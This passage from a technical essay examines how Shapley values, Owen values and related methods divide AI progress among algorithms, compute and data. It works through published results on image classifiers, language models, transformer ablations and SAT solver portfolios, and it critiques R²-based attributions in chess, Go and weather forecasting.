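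Selection bias can also change the division without changing the predicted total. In the earlier example, the true effects of time and log compute were both 0.15 and log compute grew by 1.4 a year, so performance rose by 0.36 a year and algorithms supplied 42% of the gain. If developers with better algorithms use more compute, a regression might estimate a time effect of 0.108 and a compute effect of 0.18. The predicted yearly gain is still 0.36, but the algorithm share falls to 30%. With selection of the same strength in the other direction, the share would be 53%.

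Experiments can replace the predictions. Ho and colleagues describe one in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 programs for solving logic problems on hardware from 1999, and early-2000s programs on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. With two factors, the difference between the Shapley values equals the difference between the gains from improving each factor alone, so hardware and algorithms get roughly equal credit, however large their interaction was.

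*Pretraining progress is mostly data* fills in a similar table for language models by training combinations of model recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, $10^{19}$ operations, newer data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The measured joint gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two gains overlapped substantially.

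If we treat both separate gains as improvements on the 2019 baseline and work in logarithms, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it changes first and 52% if it changes last. The Shapley value averages these shares, giving data 72% and recipes 28%. The interaction is negative, so half of the overlap is subtracted from each factor's separate gain.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variance in test scores across the grid. The two statements are compatible, because the grid's scores come from a smaller budget than the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains, and effects that nearly add up in test scores need not multiply when converted to compute. The remaining 12% also includes noise, since most combinations in the grid have only one training run.

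### Results for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu divide the gains between eleven pairs of networks. BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large recent models, and the last column repeats the calculation with log-odds in place of accuracy points:

| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none | 65.0% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none | 70.6% |
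| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% | 39.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% | 43.0% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
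| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |

Algorithms receive between 25% and 71%, compute between 29% and 50%, and data up to 28%. The paper's text gives a range of 30% to 55% for compute, but compute's share is below 50% for every pair in its tables. Data's share is zero in the first two rows because AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were all trained on the same number of images, which makes data a null player.

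Switching to log-odds changes the algorithm share by at most 1.4 points, which suggests that the choice of units matters little. It doesn't test the regression, since both versions use the same predictions. The log-odds table also contains a mistake. Shapley shares must add up to 100% by the efficiency property, but those for AlexNet to BiT-L add up to 98.6% and those for AlexNet to ViT-H/14 to 103.1%, differences too large to come from rounding.

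Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This fits the steps from AlexNet to the large recent models fairly well, but not the steps from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, where data receives more than 20% and algorithms about a third or less.

The published shares have no confidence intervals, although the coefficients behind them are very uncertain. Most of the algorithmic contribution comes through better use of compute, whose time coefficient is 0.159 with an interval from 0.028 to 0.212. As a rough guide, if this contribution were proportional to the coefficient and everything else stayed fixed, the algorithm share for AlexNet to ResNet-50 would range from about 31% to 71%. That range is far wider than the differences between neighbouring rows of the table.

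### Results for language models

For language, Ho and colleagues divide the fall in predicted perplexity among larger models, more data, and better use of each. Adding the two kinds of better use gives the algorithm share. Their preprint and conference version give these figures:

| Pair | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 40.8% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 32.9% | 32.1% |
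| RNN (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 24.6% | 32.9% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 18.9% | 24.4% |
| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 (2019) | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 7.2% | 7.4% |
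| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 12.8% | 12.9% |

The RNN, or recurrent neural network, is an older design that reads text one token at a time. The range is 5% to 41% in the preprint and 5% to 44% in the conference version, but 5% to 40% in the summary of results in both versions. The conference version describes its shares as illustrative point estimates.

The conference table leaves out better use of parameters because its share is almost always zero. Readers can recover the missing figures because the efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to 100%. The three published shares for RNN to LSTM add up to 101.1%, so the omitted share must be about −1%, and the algorithm share is closer to 43% than 44%. The omitted share is also slightly negative in most other rows, which means that, in the fitted equation, models used their parameters a little less well over time.

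Most rows hardly changed between the versions, but the algorithms' share for RNN to GPT-2 rose by 8 points. The new figure is hard to reconcile with the neighbouring rows. Algorithms are credited with only 5% of the gain from the Transformer to GPT-2, so their share should be lower for RNN to GPT-2 than for RNN to Transformer. In the preprint it falls from 32.9% to 24.6%, but in the new version it rises from 32.1% to 32.9%.

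Algorithms generally receive less credit when the starting model is more recent. The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the falling share isn't evidence of a slowdown. It has to come from faster growth in model size and data, or from the shape of the loss curve. Ho and colleagues favour the faster growth of compute, especially around 2018 and 2019. In a separate test, they allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to differ before and after various dates, and found no sign that it slowed after the transformer. When the starting point is fixed at the Transformer, the algorithmic share instead rises, from 5% of the gain to GPT-2, about a year later, to 13% of the gain to Gopher, about three years later.

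### When the share is a ratio of growth rates

In one special case the order of the changes doesn't matter. Suppose that performance depends only on compute $C$ multiplied by algorithm quality $A$, on a logarithmic scale:

$$P = k\ln(AC) + b$$

Let $\ln A$ grow by $g_A$ a year and $\ln C$ by $g_C$. Over $T$ years, new algorithms alone add $kg_AT$, new compute alone adds $kg_CT$, and the two together add exactly the sum. There is no interaction to divide, so every order gives the same answer, and the Shapley share of algorithms is

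$$\frac{kg_AT}{kg_AT + kg_CT} = \frac{g_A}{g_A+g_C}$$

This is also algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute. The two shares are therefore equal when the performance measure is linear in log effective compute, but they can differ if the equation has another form.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a logarithmic scale of this kind. It measures how long more than 500 professionals took to do work tasks with the help of 13 language models, and attributes 58% of the gains in efficiency to compute and 42% to algorithms and software. The share for algorithms is what remains of the improvement over time after subtracting the effect of compute. The compute coefficient is −0.061 with a standard error of 0.059, so its 95% interval is consistent with compute explaining all of the improvement or none of it.

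The 22,000-fold algorithmic gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023 came alongside roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. The formula gives

$$\frac{\ln 22{,}000}{\ln 22{,}000 + \ln 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{10.0}{10.0+13.8} = 42\%$$

The compute figure is approximate. In a chart in the conference version, compute grows 17 million-fold, which lowers the algorithm share of effective compute to 37.5%. Gundlach and colleagues restate the growth as seven orders of magnitude, which gives 38%. With any of these figures, the algorithm share is well above most of the Shapley shares of performance, including the 22% for the nine years from the RNN to Gopher.

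### Why the performance shares are lower

Curvature seems an obvious explanation, since each further doubling of effective compute removes less loss than the one before. But if loss depends only on the product $AC$, curvature has the wrong effect. Let the removable loss fall as $(AC)^{-k}$, and let $x$ and $y$ be the total growth of $\ln A$ and $\ln C$. Applying the Shapley formula gives

$$\frac{\phi_A}{\phi_C} = \frac{(1-e^{-kx})(1+e^{-ky})}{(1-e^{-ky})(1+e^{-kx})} = \frac{\tanh(kx/2)}{\tanh(ky/2)}$$

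The function tanh is almost linear at first, then levels off at 1. When the gains are large, either factor alone could have removed most of the loss, so each share approaches half. With $x$ at 10.0, $y$ at 13.8 and an exponent of 1/20, the algorithm share is 42.4%, slightly more than the 42% from growth rates.

The actual equation has separate terms for parameters and data, and this makes a bigger difference. Doubling either one doubles compute, but with the preprint's coefficients, at the smallest sizes in the data set, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.115 and doubling the data lowers it by only 0.059. Nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress works like extra data, so it counts in full as effective compute but lowers the loss by less than the same growth in parameters would.

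To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose that the million-fold growth in compute was split equally between parameters and data, and that the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain came from better use of each in the same proportions as in the preprint. The Shapley share of algorithms then falls from 42% to 33% when measured in loss, and to 34% when measured in perplexity.

The choice of models probably explains most of the remaining gap. The million-fold figure follows the general trend, but the table compares particular models, including GPT-3 and Gopher, which were among the largest of their time. If the product of parameters and data grew ten-billion-fold over nine years instead, the same calculation would give algorithms about 24% of the fall in loss and 27% of the fall in perplexity. That much growth is plausible between a small recurrent network of 2012 and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher.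 The published share for this pair is slightly lower, at 21.8%.

### Dependence on the endpoints

The vision results depend just as heavily on which models are compared. Shapley values attribute 41% of the gain from AlexNet to BiT-L to algorithms, but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Both figures can be correct, because compute and data grew faster in the later step.

The shares for a long step also don't follow from those for the shorter steps within it. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the error rate fell by 24.2 points from AlexNet to BiT-L, including 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, so the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 must account for 13.8 points (their table lists 23.7, which is inconsistent with the other rows). If algorithms get 64.9% of the 13.8 points and 30.7% of the 10.4, their share of the whole gain is 50%, compared with 41% when the calculation goes directly from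 AlexNet to BiT-L.

Some of this difference arises because the shares apply to predicted gains, while the weights here are actual gains. The rest arises because the direct calculation includes hybrids with AlexNet's date and BiT-L's compute, while the two-step version uses only hybrids of networks that were closer in time. Shorter steps need less extrapolation and follow the actual history more closely, but the analyst has to choose the intermediate networks.

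### Dependence on how inputs are grouped

Shapley shares also depend on how many factors the analyst lists. In the first example, suppose that the new algorithm consists of a new architecture and a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training), and that the 16-point interaction requires both, plus the extra compute. If the analyst treats the architecture and optimiser as separate factors, each of the three factors receives a third of the interaction. The two algorithmic factors together receive 14.7 points, or 49%, instead of 40%. Listing more algorithmic components that the interaction requires would raise their combined share further, towards 67%, without any change in the scores. Splitting compute in two instead, under the same assumption, would lower the algorithm share to 31%.

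The vision and language studies group their inputs differently. For vision, Erdil and Besiroglu treat compute and data as separate factors, even though training on more images usually takes more compute. For language, Ho and colleagues treat model size and data as separate factors and have no factor for compute, which is roughly the product of the two. Their estimate that compute scaling supplied 60% to 95% of the gains is the sum of the model size and data shares. For the vision gain between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, adding the data share to the compute share would raise it from 41% to 66%.

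The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, is one way to address this problem. The analyst first sorts the factors into groups, then averages only over orders in which the members of each group stay together. A group's total then equals the Shapley value it would have as a single factor. In the example, the algorithm share stays at 40% however many components the analyst lists, and the method divides that 40% among the components.

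The analyst has to choose the groups, and better training data could belong with either algorithms or data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues for separate compute, algorithm and data terms. The choice could decide the result for language models, because Ho and colleagues can't distinguish better data from better use of data. In their preprint, data efficiency accounts for 4% to 36% of the gain between two models, depending on the pair, and better use of parameters for only 0.6% to 4.9%. If all the data efficiency came from cleaner text, moving it to the data group would leave algorithms with less than 5% of the gain for every pair.

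Shapley interaction indices respond to a different problem, the arbitrary division of joint gains. For two factors $i$ and $j$, they average the quantity

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

over the combinations $S$ of the other factors. With only two factors, this is simply the 16 points from the example. Some versions, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, make the separate and joint effects add up to the whole, so the analyst can report 10 points for compute, 4 for the algorithm and 16 for the two together. That gives more information than a 60–40 split and needs no rule for sharing the interaction. It also gives up the single percentage that makes Shapley shares easy to quote, and its estimates still rely on hybrids that nobody has trained.

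## Dividing a gain among individual innovations

The divisions so far treat "algorithms" as a single factor, but an analyst can also divide the algorithmic gain among individual innovations, such as a better optimiser, a new activation function and a new way of encoding word order. The innovations are then the players in the Shapley calculation, and the value of a set of innovations is the compute-equivalent gain of a system that uses exactly those. The calculation works best in logarithms, where an innovation that doesn't interact with the others is credited with its full gain.

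### What a full division requires

A regression on historical models can't supply the missing scores, because developers usually adopt several innovations at about the same time, so someone has to train the combinations. Ten innovations have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations. Training each one once with $10^{19}$ operations would take about $10^{22}$ operations in total, close to the $1.3\times10^{22}$ that Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. The actual total would be several times higher, because finding a learning rate for each combination and averaging out noise both require more runs.

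Removing one innovation at a time from the new system takes only 11 runs, as does adding one at a time to the old system, so doing both takes 22. If innovations interact only in pairs, the average of an innovation's two results is exactly its Shapley value. The Shapley value includes half of each interaction, and so does the average, because adding an innovation alone captures none of its interactions and removing it from the full system captures all of them.

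Sampling makes no such assumption. The analyst draws random orders, adds the innovations one by one in each order, and averages the gains recorded for each innovation. With ten innovations, each order passes through eleven systems. The first and last are the same in every order, so each order adds at most nine new runs, and 20 orders need at most 182 runs in total. The gains in each order add up to the whole gain, so the averages do too. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the sampling error.

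### Three innovations, two of which overlap

Suppose innovations A and B each reduce the compute needed 8-fold when added alone to an old system, and C reduces it 4-fold. A and B partly solve the same problem, so together they reduce it 16-fold instead of 64-fold. C is independent of both, so all three together reduce it 64-fold.

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
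| Add one to the old system | 8 | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| Remove one from the new system | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Add one, shrunk to fit the total | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| Remove one, stretched to fit the total | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

C ranks last if the analyst adds each innovation on its own and first if the analyst removes each on its own. It ties with the others under the Shapley value. The last two rules raise each individual gain to the same power so that the gains multiply to the correct total. This also changes C's credit, even though C is not part of the overlap.

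### Ablations of a small transformer

An ablation experiment reverts one component of a working system and measures how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, comparing the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. Moving normalisation (a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) back to its older position raised the compute needed 1.87-fold. Older position encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence, raised it 1.44-fold, and an older activation function raised it 1.17-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

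Multiplying the individual gains from the four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33-fold when they reverted all four at once. Including the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers, they measured a 7.9-fold combined gain, while multiplication predicts 21.7-fold.

Nearly all of that discrepancy comes from the four later changes. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of about 6 in both cases (21.7 / 3.55 and 7.9 / 1.33), so the comparison gives no evidence that the later changes overlap with the transformer.

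The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold figures come from scaling curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the gains from individual changes come from training runs at one size. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual runs for the combined gains too, they get 2.7-fold for the four changes and 5.9-fold for the whole step from LSTMs. On a log scale, the four changes then account for 56% of the whole gain, compared with 14% when both figures come from the fitted curves.

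The shortfall resembles the overlap between A and B, but the interaction has the opposite sign. When innovations overlap, removing them one at a time understates their combined gain (see the 16 in the table). Here the single removals overstate it, which happens when components work better together than apart, so reverting one also removes part of the others' benefit. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T.

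If the four changes interact only in pairs, the gains from adding each one alone to the 2017 design would multiply to $1.33^2/3.55$, or 0.5. Adding them separately would then, on balance, have doubled the compute needed, which is hard to reconcile with researchers having found each of them useful. Replacing 1.33 with 2.7 gives a more believable 2.1-fold gain. Either the 1.33 figure exaggerates the shortfall or some interactions involve more than two changes.

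### Why proportional shrinking is not a Shapley division

To allow for the shortfall in their historical total, Gundlach and colleagues shrink every constant-gain innovation in proportion to its logarithm. Using the overall figures, this means raising each single gain to the power

$$\frac{\ln 7.9}{\ln 21.7} = 0.67$$

An innovation that gives a 2-fold gain in a single ablation then counts as $2^{0.67}$, or about 1.6-fold. The figures for the four later changes instead give a power of 0.23, which reduces the same innovation to only 1.2-fold. The published total for constant-gain innovations is 2.6-fold, close to 1.33 times the 2-fold gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models. This suggests that Gundlach and colleagues applied the 0.23 power to the four changes and did not adjust the mixture-of-experts gain.

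This method needs only the single gains and the combined gain, whereas a Shapley division of four changes needs all 16 combinations. With two innovations, the difference between the methods has a simple form. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the logarithms of the gains lost by removing each one, and $T$ the logarithm of the combined gain. The Shapley value of the first innovation minus its proportional credit is

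$$\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}\left(1-\frac{T}{r_1+r_2}\right)$$

Proportional shrinking and the Shapley value agree if the two single gains are equal or if there is no interaction. Otherwise, when the combined gain is less than the product of the single gains, the Shapley value gives the larger innovation more credit than proportional shrinking does. Suppose removing one innovation loses a factor of 4, removing the other loses a factor of 2, and the two together give only a 4-fold gain. Proportional shrinking credits them with 2.5-fold and 1.6-fold, and the Shapley value with 2.8-fold and 1.4-fold. With three or more innovations, the methods can disagree even when all the single gains are equal, because the interaction may involve only some of the innovations.

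### Treating a year's innovations as one player

Grouping innovations makes it practical to test every combination of groups. The grid of model recipes and data sets in the previous section groups them by year, with one published recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The researchers kept the tokenizer, context length and batch size fixed. At each of five budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, they looked for the best division of compute between model size and data.

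Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. An equation without interactions explained 88% of the variance in these scores, but it has 12 adjustable effects and the grid has only 49 combinations. The same equation would explain about a quarter of the variance in 49 random numbers. The usual correction for this, adjusted R², lowers the 88% to 84%.

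This figure, though high, doesn't measure how changes within a recipe interact. Newer recipes changed normalisation, position encodings, activation functions and optimisers together, so the experiment can't divide the recipes' 3.7-fold gain among these changes.

### Shapley values for competing solvers

Researchers have applied Shapley values to individual algorithms most fully in Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solving. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software, and regular competitions compare solvers on hundreds of problems.

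Several SAT solvers can run side by side as a portfolio, whose result on each problem is the best result of any member. An analyst can therefore run each solver alone on each problem and calculate the performance of every possible portfolio from those results, whereas measuring every combination of AI innovations requires training a model for each one.

Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed using the Shapley value to measure what an algorithm contributes to a portfolio. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied it to the SAT competitions of 2009 to 2014. Their score counts the problems solved and uses speed only to break ties. If speed is left out, the Shapley value splits one point for each problem equally among the solvers that can solve it. Fréchette and colleagues also proved that the time needed to compute the values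 grows only polynomially with the numbers of solvers and problems, although the number of portfolios grows exponentially.

The choice of measure changed the rankings considerably. In the 2013 track for practical applications, the solver minipure ranked third from last by the number of problems it solved when run alone, but second by Shapley value, because it solved problems that few others could. In the 2014 track for specially designed problems, SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value because many of the problems it solved had few other solvers. Each of those problems had at least one other solver, though, so removing SparrowToRiss would have barely affected the full portfolio's performance.

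Constraint solvers, which handle a broader class of problems, show a similar pattern. Dang (2022), in *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, found that the best partner for the winner of one track of a 2021 competition was Yuck, which ranked second to last. Adding Yuck raised performance from 50% to 62% of what all the participating solvers achieved together. However, Dang's printed formula gives every subset equal weight, so it defines the Banzhaf value, a related measure whose credits need not add up to the whole.

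A portfolio of solvers is a poor model of the innovations inside one neural network. Two solvers run side by side cannot solve a problem that neither solves alone, so a portfolio can show overlap but not the kind of mutual dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found. Dividing credit within a portfolio also assigns it to whole programs, each of which combines many ideas.

### Crediting a solver only against its predecessors

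The ordinary Shapley value averages over orders in which a 2014 solver arrives before a 2007 one. An old solver that first cracked a set of problems therefore has to share the credit with every later solver that can do the same. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, introduced the temporal Shapley value to correct this. It averages only over orders in which older solvers come first, and treats solvers from the same year as simultaneous. If $T$ is the set of solvers from solver $i$'s year and $E$ is the set of all earlier ones, its credit is

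$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq T\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|T|-|S|-1)!}{|T|!}\bigl[v(E\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(E\cup S)\bigr]$$

The credits for each year add up to that year's advance in the state of the art. If only one solver appears each year, its credit is its improvement on everything before it.

Kotthoff and colleagues illustrate the difference with four solvers and three problems. Solvers 2 and 3 appear in 2015 and each solve a different problem. Solver 1 appears in 2016 and solves both of those problems. Solver 4 appears in 2017 and is the only one to solve the third problem.

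| Measure | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Temporal Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solver 1 is the best program to own, but it added nothing to what was already possible. The ordinary Shapley value therefore better shows which solvers are useful now, while the temporal version better shows who advanced the field.

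Kotthoff and colleagues applied both the ordinary and the temporal Shapley value to 38 solvers from the random-problem tracks of five SAT competitions between 2007 and 2014. Dimetheus, from 2014, fell from first place under the ordinary value to ninth under the temporal one, because earlier solvers could already handle many of the problems it solved. Two 2007 solvers, March-KS and KCNFS, rose from 27th and 28th to seventh and eighth. The yearly totals show almost no progress in 2013 and a substantial advance in 2014, mostly due to dimetheus.

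The temporal value also favours solvers from the first year in the data. Three programs from 2007 took the top three places, partly because the calculation included no earlier solvers, so the 2007 group received credit for every problem it solved, including any that older programs could solve.

Lars Kotthoff extended the analysis to 2016–2020 for the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. He ran the top, median and bottom solvers from each year's competition on the same hardware, using 400 problems from the 2020 competition. Apart from the first-year solvers, Kissat, the 2020 winner, had the highest temporal value. Its changes were almost entirely more efficient data structures and algorithms. Candy and smallsat had the highest values for 2017 and 2019, respectively. Both introduced new search heuristics, but neither won.

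Kotthoff concluded that new techniques and better implementations had contributed equally to the state of the art, but called the analysis limited. The sample of three solvers a year is a particular weakness because the measure assigns credit according to which solver came first. If an omitted solver was the first to solve a group of problems, a later solver in the sample receives its credit. The calculation also credits each solver as a whole, so the equal division depends on classifying each one by its main novelty.

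Applying the temporal rule to neural networks would save many training runs. Ten innovations from ten different years have only one permitted order, so they need 11 runs instead of 1,024. Two innovations a year for five years would need 16 runs. But the rule credits any overlap entirely to the earlier innovation. In the earlier example, A would receive 8-fold and B 2-fold if A came a year before B, and the figures would be reversed if B came a year before A.

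### Innovations that presuppose earlier ones

Some combinations have no score because one innovation cannot be used without another. Rotary position encodings, for example, modify the transformer's attention mechanism, so they cannot be added to an LSTM that has no attention. Other innovations can be used without the ones they usually accompany, but lose much of their value. The Adam optimiser, for instance, makes transformers train more efficiently, but most leading LSTMs used other optimisers.

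Suppose an architecture gives an 8-fold gain and a later refinement doubles it to 16-fold, but the refinement does nothing without the architecture. If the analyst assigns the refinement alone a logarithmic gain of zero and averages the logarithmic gains over both orders, the architecture is credited with 11.3-fold and the refinement with 1.4-fold. Half of the refinement's logarithmic gain goes to the architecture, which made it possible. If the analyst allows only the order in which the architecture comes first, the credits are 8-fold and 2-fold.

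The temporal Shapley value uses the second approach, but it also orders innovations by date when neither depends on the other. It is a special case of Faigle and Kern's 1992 method for games with precedence constraints, in which the analyst states which innovations require which others and averages over every order that respects those requirements. That method could divide the overlap between a new optimiser and a new activation function equally, even if one appeared years before the other. It needs more training runs than a strict order by date, and the analyst has to judge what counts as a requirement.

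### One innovation counted as two

The credits also depend on how the work is divided into separate innovations. Suppose a second laboratory publishes B′, which does the same thing as B in the three-innovation example. The overlap between A and B is now split three ways, so A's Shapley credit falls from 4-fold to 3.2-fold, while the combined credit of B and B′ rises from 4-fold to 5-fold. Assigning credit by removing one innovation at a time would give B and B′ none, because each makes the other redundant.

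Fréchette and colleagues found that two solvers in the 2014 SAT competition, Riss and Riss.1, had identical scores in the track for specially designed problems. Removing only one of them would not have changed the solvers' combined performance, but each had a Shapley value of 6.9. If only one had entered, it would have received more than 6.9 but less than the pair's combined 13.8. Entering a copy therefore raises a team's total credit and lowers its rivals' credit, unless no rival can solve the same problems. The temporal Shapley value gives no credit to a copy that appears in a later year, but it treats copies from the same year as the ordinary Shapley value does.

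Real innovations are rarely exact copies of each other, but the boundaries between them are often unclear. Gundlach and colleagues count the change in normalisation as one of the four improvements they reverted, although it combines a new position in the network with a simpler formula. They measured an 87% gain from the position and a 9% gain from the formula. Listing the two separately would give five players instead of four and could change the credit assigned to every innovation that interacts with either one. Grouping related changes, as the Owen value does, prevents this only if analysts agree on the groups.

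### Rankings that change with training scale

Even a complete set of 1,024 runs would rank innovations only at the scale of those runs. For example, the Chinchilla rule sets how to divide compute between model size and data, and its estimated gain falls and then rises as compute grows. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2-fold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, it ranks below the Chinchilla rule at $10^{16}$ operations, above it at $10^{19}$ and below it again at $10^{23}$. Correctly calculated Shapley values could therefore rank the two innovations differently at different compute budgets.

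Some rankings in the grid of recipes and data sets may also reverse as compute grows. The 2022 recipe, GPT-NeoX, did better than GPT-2's at budgets up to $3.16\times10^{18}$ operations but worse at $10^{19}$, although the researchers suspect noise in the benchmarks. The Pile, a large and varied data set, did much worse than the small OpenWebText, but the researchers expect that order to reverse in larger runs, which would exhaust OpenWebText's roughly nine billion tokens. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large models can learn from lower-quality text and repeating a small data set harms them more.

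Some innovations matter mainly because they keep large training runs stable. If a small run is stable without them, every method of dividing the gain gives them little credit at that scale, even if the analyst trains every combination of innovations. At a scale where training fails without them, the old system may never reach the new system's performance, so their compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

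## Share of variance explained and share of progress

Analysts also use the Shapley value to divide a regression's R² among its variables. The resulting percentages look like shares of progress, but R² concerns the differences among systems. It compares the errors of the regression's predictions, $\hat y_i$, with the errors from guessing the average, $\bar y$, for every system:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

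A regression of performance on compute alone does not use release dates, so shuffling the dates among the systems would erase any improvement over time but leave R² unchanged.

Suppose performance rises by 10 points a year for ten years, and extra compute causes the whole rise. If systems also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compute explains about 89% of the variance. If that standard deviation is 30 points, compute explains only 48%, although it still causes all of the improvement.

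### One regression in five domains

Thompson and colleagues regressed performance on the base-10 logarithm of computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The last column below comes from their separate regressions of log compute on the calendar year:

| Domain | Gain from ten times more compute | R² | Observations | Variance in log compute explained by the year |
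|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 | 74% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 | 98% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 16% |
| Drilling success at BP | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 94% |

Only the BP analysis allows for a time trend. In the other four domains, compute is the only variable, so its estimated contribution includes the effect of any algorithms that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they conclude that computing power, "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", accounts for at least half of all improvement. For chess, they give algorithmic improvement independent of compute as an example of what lies behind the unexplained 12%. But that 12% doesn't measure the contribution of algorithms, because it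 excludes algorithmic gains that rose in step with compute and includes noise in the ratings.

Multiplying the yearly growth of log compute by the Elo gain from each tenfold increase in compute gives an estimate of compute's contribution to yearly improvement. In chess, log compute grew by 0.14 a year, so compute accounts for $0.14 \times 242$, or about 34, of the 37.6 Elo points that programs gained each year (90%). In Go, it accounts for $0.29 \times 246$, or about 71, of 84 points (85%). Compute's share of improvement is therefore similar in the two games, although their R² values are 39 percentage points apart. Go's R² is lower because programs with similar compute differed more in strength. The Go estimate is rougher because the 84 points a year covers the period since the 1970s, while the compute data starts in 1990.

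### How much credit compute takes from algorithms

The 90% and 85% figures still use a compute coefficient from a regression with no time trend. Let true performance be

$$y = kc + \gamma t + e$$

where $c$ is log compute, growing by $\rho$ a year, and $\gamma$ is the yearly gain from better algorithms. Let $q$ be the share of the variance in $c$ that the date explains. If $e$ is unrelated to compute and date, a regression on compute alone gives a coefficient of $k + q\gamma/\rho$. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives the yearly gain credited to compute:

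$$k\rho + q\gamma$$

The true total is $k\rho + \gamma$, so the method credits compute with all of its own contribution plus a fraction $q$ of the algorithms' contribution. In chess, $q$ is 0.88, so the method would credit compute with 94% of the improvement if algorithms had produced half of it, and with 88% if algorithms had produced all of it.

The estimate of 90% for chess is therefore weak evidence that compute drove most of the progress. It can't be used to solve for the true share either, because the regression on the year used 43 programs and the regression on compute used 31. The estimate for weather forecasting is even less informative. The error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or 0.062 degrees a year, and the regression attributes about 95% of that decline to compute. Because $q$ is 0.98, it would have attributed nearly all of the decline to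 compute whatever the cause.

The chess data can also count software improvements as compute. Thompson and colleagues measured compute by the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends on the software as well as the hardware. If a programmer makes a program examine twice as many positions per second on the same chip, the data record a doubling of compute.

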